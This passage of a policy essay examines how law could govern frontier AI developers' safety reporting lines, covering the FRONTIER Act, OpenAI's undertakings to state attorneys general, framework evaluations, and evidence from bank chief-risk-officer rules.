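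This goes further than an audit, which checks whether a company follows its framework. The verifier could conclude that the framework or the governance behind it is inadequate and recommend, for instance, that the head of safety report to a board committee. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do in response. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the government would receive it. The bill does not directly require companies to follow such recommendations, but it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

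Regulators could also create a board duty. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for every topic in the framework, including internal governance. In principle, the Under Secretary could require a board risk committee that Congress never voted on. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", so a company would probably contest such a rule.

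The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone, including an officer or director, who willfully broke such an order or willfully directed others to break it could go to prison for up to ten years. Officers and directors would face personal liability only in this situation, so a director who had failed to notice the danger beforehand would not be liable.

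The bill would also override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would probably leave in place the requirement to show staff warnings to directors, since it concerns communication inside the company. It would probably override the state duties to comply with a published framework, but the federal duty would be stricter, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation lasts.

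Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing in August for a September markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

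### OpenAI's undertakings

OpenAI has accepted stricter terms than any of these laws contain. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI therefore needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to oppose its restructuring. Both agreed in October 2025, in return for a set of undertakings.

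Several of these concern the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees safety and security across the organization, including how the company develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk limits. The company's directors must also put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions, whereas an ordinary public benefit corporation may balance the two.

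The committee had four members at the time. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer. Almost all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI committed to having, within a year, at least two foundation directors who do not serve on both boards, including the committee's chair.

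This is a structural duty, and it gives a board committee the power to stop a release, which no statute does. It does not change who the safety team reports to, because the announced terms do not let the committee appoint or dismiss the head of safety. The duty applies only to OpenAI. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled the company and it needed their consent. No attorney general had the same leverage over Google, Meta or Anthropic, because no charity controls them and they did not need such consent.

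## Should the law fix who the safety team reports to?

A law could connect the safety team to the board in three ways. Under sole reporting, the head of safety would answer only to the board, which would hire, pay and dismiss that person. Under dual reporting, the head of safety would answer to both the board and the chief executive, as American rules require of chief risk officers at large banks. Under guaranteed access, the head of safety would still report to the chief executive but could speak to the directors without needing permission. The main argument for legislating supports all three, but most of the objections apply more strongly to sole reporting than to guaranteed access. The best evidence comes from banks and is limited.

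### The conflict of interest

The main argument for a rule is that executives who gain from a release should not control what the board hears about its risks. A chief executive who is racing a competitor wants to release a model soon, and so do the researchers who built it. If a safety test gives an ambiguous result, they all have an interest in finding it reassuring. The head of safety may disagree, but in many companies the directors learn of this only if the chief executive tells them.

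Schuett finds the same pressure in developers' safety frameworks, several of which promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. His cautionary example is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Altman soon returned, and directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned. Schuett doesn't claim better reporting would have changed the outcome.

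Schuett proposes adding internal auditors who report to the board, which does not require moving the safety team. The auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its framework. They could also hear from an engineer whose research lead has threatened to fire anyone who speaks up. Schuett expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and may have to include an internal audit requirement, since developers shouldn't "grade their own homework". He acknowledges that audits can delay releases, that executives find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI.

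*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as one way to provide the assurance that the EU Code's Commitment 8 calls for. Auditors could examine the model, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it behaves. They could also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, or the company's governance, including who approves a release and who can override an objection.

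Auditing the model addresses the danger most directly, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, because companies change how they make decisions less often than they change their models. So it should be fairly cheap to check whether bad news reaches the directors. For the technical work, a company could employ its own head of audit and bring in outside specialists, though giving auditors more access increases the risk of leaks.

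Most experts in a 2023 survey supported these structures. In April and May of that year, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at such companies. On internal audit, 86% agreed that companies should have a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. A board risk committee had 81% support and a chief risk officer 79%, although only 37 and 38 people answered those questions.

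These figures are less impressive given that agreement averaged 85% across all 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording made it easy to agree. They also asked what companies should do, not what the law should require, and their statement on chief risk officers didn't specify whom the officer should report to. The survey is good evidence that experts consider these structures sensible, but it provides little evidence about whether the law should mandate them.

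### What developers do when left free

A rule would add little if developers already gave their boards independent information about risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such arrangements in twelve developers' published frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

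The median governance score was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. Scores were particularly low for the structures that would give a board its own view of risk.

| Structure | Typical result | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive risk officer | Median of 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Board risk committee | Nine of twelve at 10% or below | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
| Internal audit | Seven of twelve at 0% | Microsoft, 50% |

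The scores measure what companies have promised in one document, so a developer may have better arrangements than it describes. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, partly because it discloses little. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

A high score doesn't guarantee independence either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make those decisions or check them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews risks, but the company's leadership can decide without it.

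A later revision of the evaluation notes that Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, but still scores the May 2025 version. The evaluators, who worked for SaferAI, also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that developers will adopt board committees, risk officers and internal audit without outside pressure.

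### Objections to a rule

Critics of detailed rules argue that they encourage box-ticking and go out of date. A company could comply by creating a risk committee that meets twice a year for twenty minutes, and a reporting line that suits today's developers may not suit a company whose AI systems do most of its safety testing. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper on frontier AI regulation, compares detailed rules with broad principles and considers who should specify the requirements. One compromise is for a statute to require that directors get independent information about risk, and for a regulator to set and revise the details. Schuett notes that other industries often regulate internal audit this way. This approach gives companies less certainty and the regulator more work, because the regulator must judge whether each company's arrangement is good enough.

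A rule may also clash with how a company already works. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the EU rules, warns that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures "may conflict with existing processes and responsibility concepts". Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. A rule written for companies that only develop AI might have DeepMind's head of safety report to a board with little time for the subject. The guide adds that the Code leaves companies some leeway in how they carry out its measures. Some conflict is unavoidable, because a rule that fitted every existing structure would change nothing at a company where the chief executive controls what directors hear.

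*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, favors starting with disclosure, as California's SB 53 does. Government bodies would check companies' claims, and the evidence would inform later laws. The report warns that lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

This argument is more convincing for new safety techniques than for reporting lines. Stelling and colleagues scored four areas, and a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would score 75% on governance. The gap between that score and the median was wider for governance than for any other area. They suggest that companies may not have adopted governance practices that already exist, because risk committees and internal audit have a long history in other industries. Good methods for measuring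 AI risk, by contrast, may not exist yet.

Disclosures must also be specific to be useful as evidence. A law could require each developer to publish who can appoint and dismiss its head of safety, and how often the head of safety met the directors without executives present. Researchers could then compare companies with different arrangements, which they cannot do if companies disclose only that they have an "appropriate governance function".

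Outside verification might reduce risk more than any internal reporting line. Verifiers do not work for the chief executive, and those proposed in the FRONTIER Act would report to the government as well as the company. But the company would still hire and pay them, and they would know less about its daily work than its staff do. They would have to report at least every six months, while Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases.

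Outside reviews can also be narrow. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised one about every year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Schuett sees internal and external checks as complements, partly because executives may capture the internal auditors. A legislature that could pass only one of the two would have good reason to choose outside verification, because a report to a regulator can have an effect even when the directors don't want to hear it.

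Directors may also lack the expertise to use what they hear. Few could judge for themselves whether a test shows that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but if they know that the head of safety objects to a release, they can hire advisers to examine the reasons. Expertise also doesn't guarantee caution. Minton and colleagues found that banks whose directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2007–08 crisis and performed worse during it.

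The most serious objection is that a board's independence depends on who chooses it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. A head of safety who reported to the board would answer to directors Zuckerberg can replace.

Fortune reported that at Anthropic, by contrast, under the share structure in its October 2026 filing, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, hold a single share through a company, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. If Anthropic's head of safety reported only to the board, they would therefore answer to directors whom the chief executive and the public shareholders mostly do not choose. This would hold only while the trust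 keeps its power to elect them, which the company can amend.

The same law would therefore protect a head of safety much better at Anthropic than at Meta. A legislature could require safety reports to go to independent directors, but at Meta the controlling shareholder would still elect those directors.

### Evidence from banks

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), already requires the chief risk officer of a large American bank to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management, and the officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. According to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), the rule applies to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, and an independent director must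 chair the risk committee.

There is some evidence from before this rule that reporting lines matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 with their stock returns and return on equity between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the paper's other measures of risk governance had no significant relationship with performance, which suggests that the reporting line may matter more than just having an officer or a committee.

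This correlation may not show that the reporting line protected the banks, because each bank chose its own structure. A cautious board might ask to hear from the risk officer directly and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done better under either reporting line. The comparison also covers only one crisis and a minority of the sample, since most banks had no chief risk officer before the crisis.

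Aebi and colleagues also measured returns to shareholders, which are a poor match for AI safety because the worst harms from an AI model would mostly fall on people outside the company. They found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis and did worse on some measures, perhaps because their boards had pushed them to pursue profit beforehand. An AI developer's directors might likewise listen carefully to the head of safety and then approve a release to keep up with a competitor.

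The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how a mandatory structure can break down. The bank had more than $200 billion in assets, yet it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates were cutting the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks and that the board had not held management accountable. It also criticized the Fed's own supervisors for not making the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

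One failure does not contradict the findings of Aebi and colleagues, because it cannot show how many others the rule has prevented. But it does show that a reporting line achieves nothing while the post is empty, and that someone outside the company has to notice the vacancy and insist on an appointment. Examiners monitor large banks continuously. American AI developers have no equivalent, so a similar rule for them might be easier to ignore.

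### Sole reporting, dual reporting or guaranteed access

Reporting only to the board would give a head of safety the most protection from the chief executive, but it has a practical drawback. Safety staff need computing power, early access to models and cooperation from the people who train them. A chief executive who does not control the safety team might leave it out of early decisions, and part-time directors could not easily step in. Reporting only to the board suits auditors better because they stand apart from the daily work, and Schuett and Gomez and colleagues propose it for auditors.

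Dual reporting keeps the head of safety among the executives while giving them a formal relationship with the board. The evidence for it is weaker than the banking rule in Regulation YY might suggest. Aebi and colleagues compared banks whose risk officer reported to the board with banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, so their result does not show that reporting to both works. Regulation YY does not specify who may dismiss the officer, who has reason to side with whoever holds that power if the board and the chief executive disagree.

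Guaranteed access to the board is the easiest option to add to an existing company. It would let the test company's head of safety take a dangerous result straight to the directors. But someone who expects to be dismissed for doing so may never use it.

American bank regulators' guidelines for large national banks, in the 2023 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, give the chief risk executive unrestricted access to the board. They also require the board or its risk committee to approve that executive's appointment, removal and pay, although the executive remains one level below the chief executive. A similar rule for AI developers would let the chief executive keep directing the safety team's daily work, but not dismiss its head without the directors' approval.
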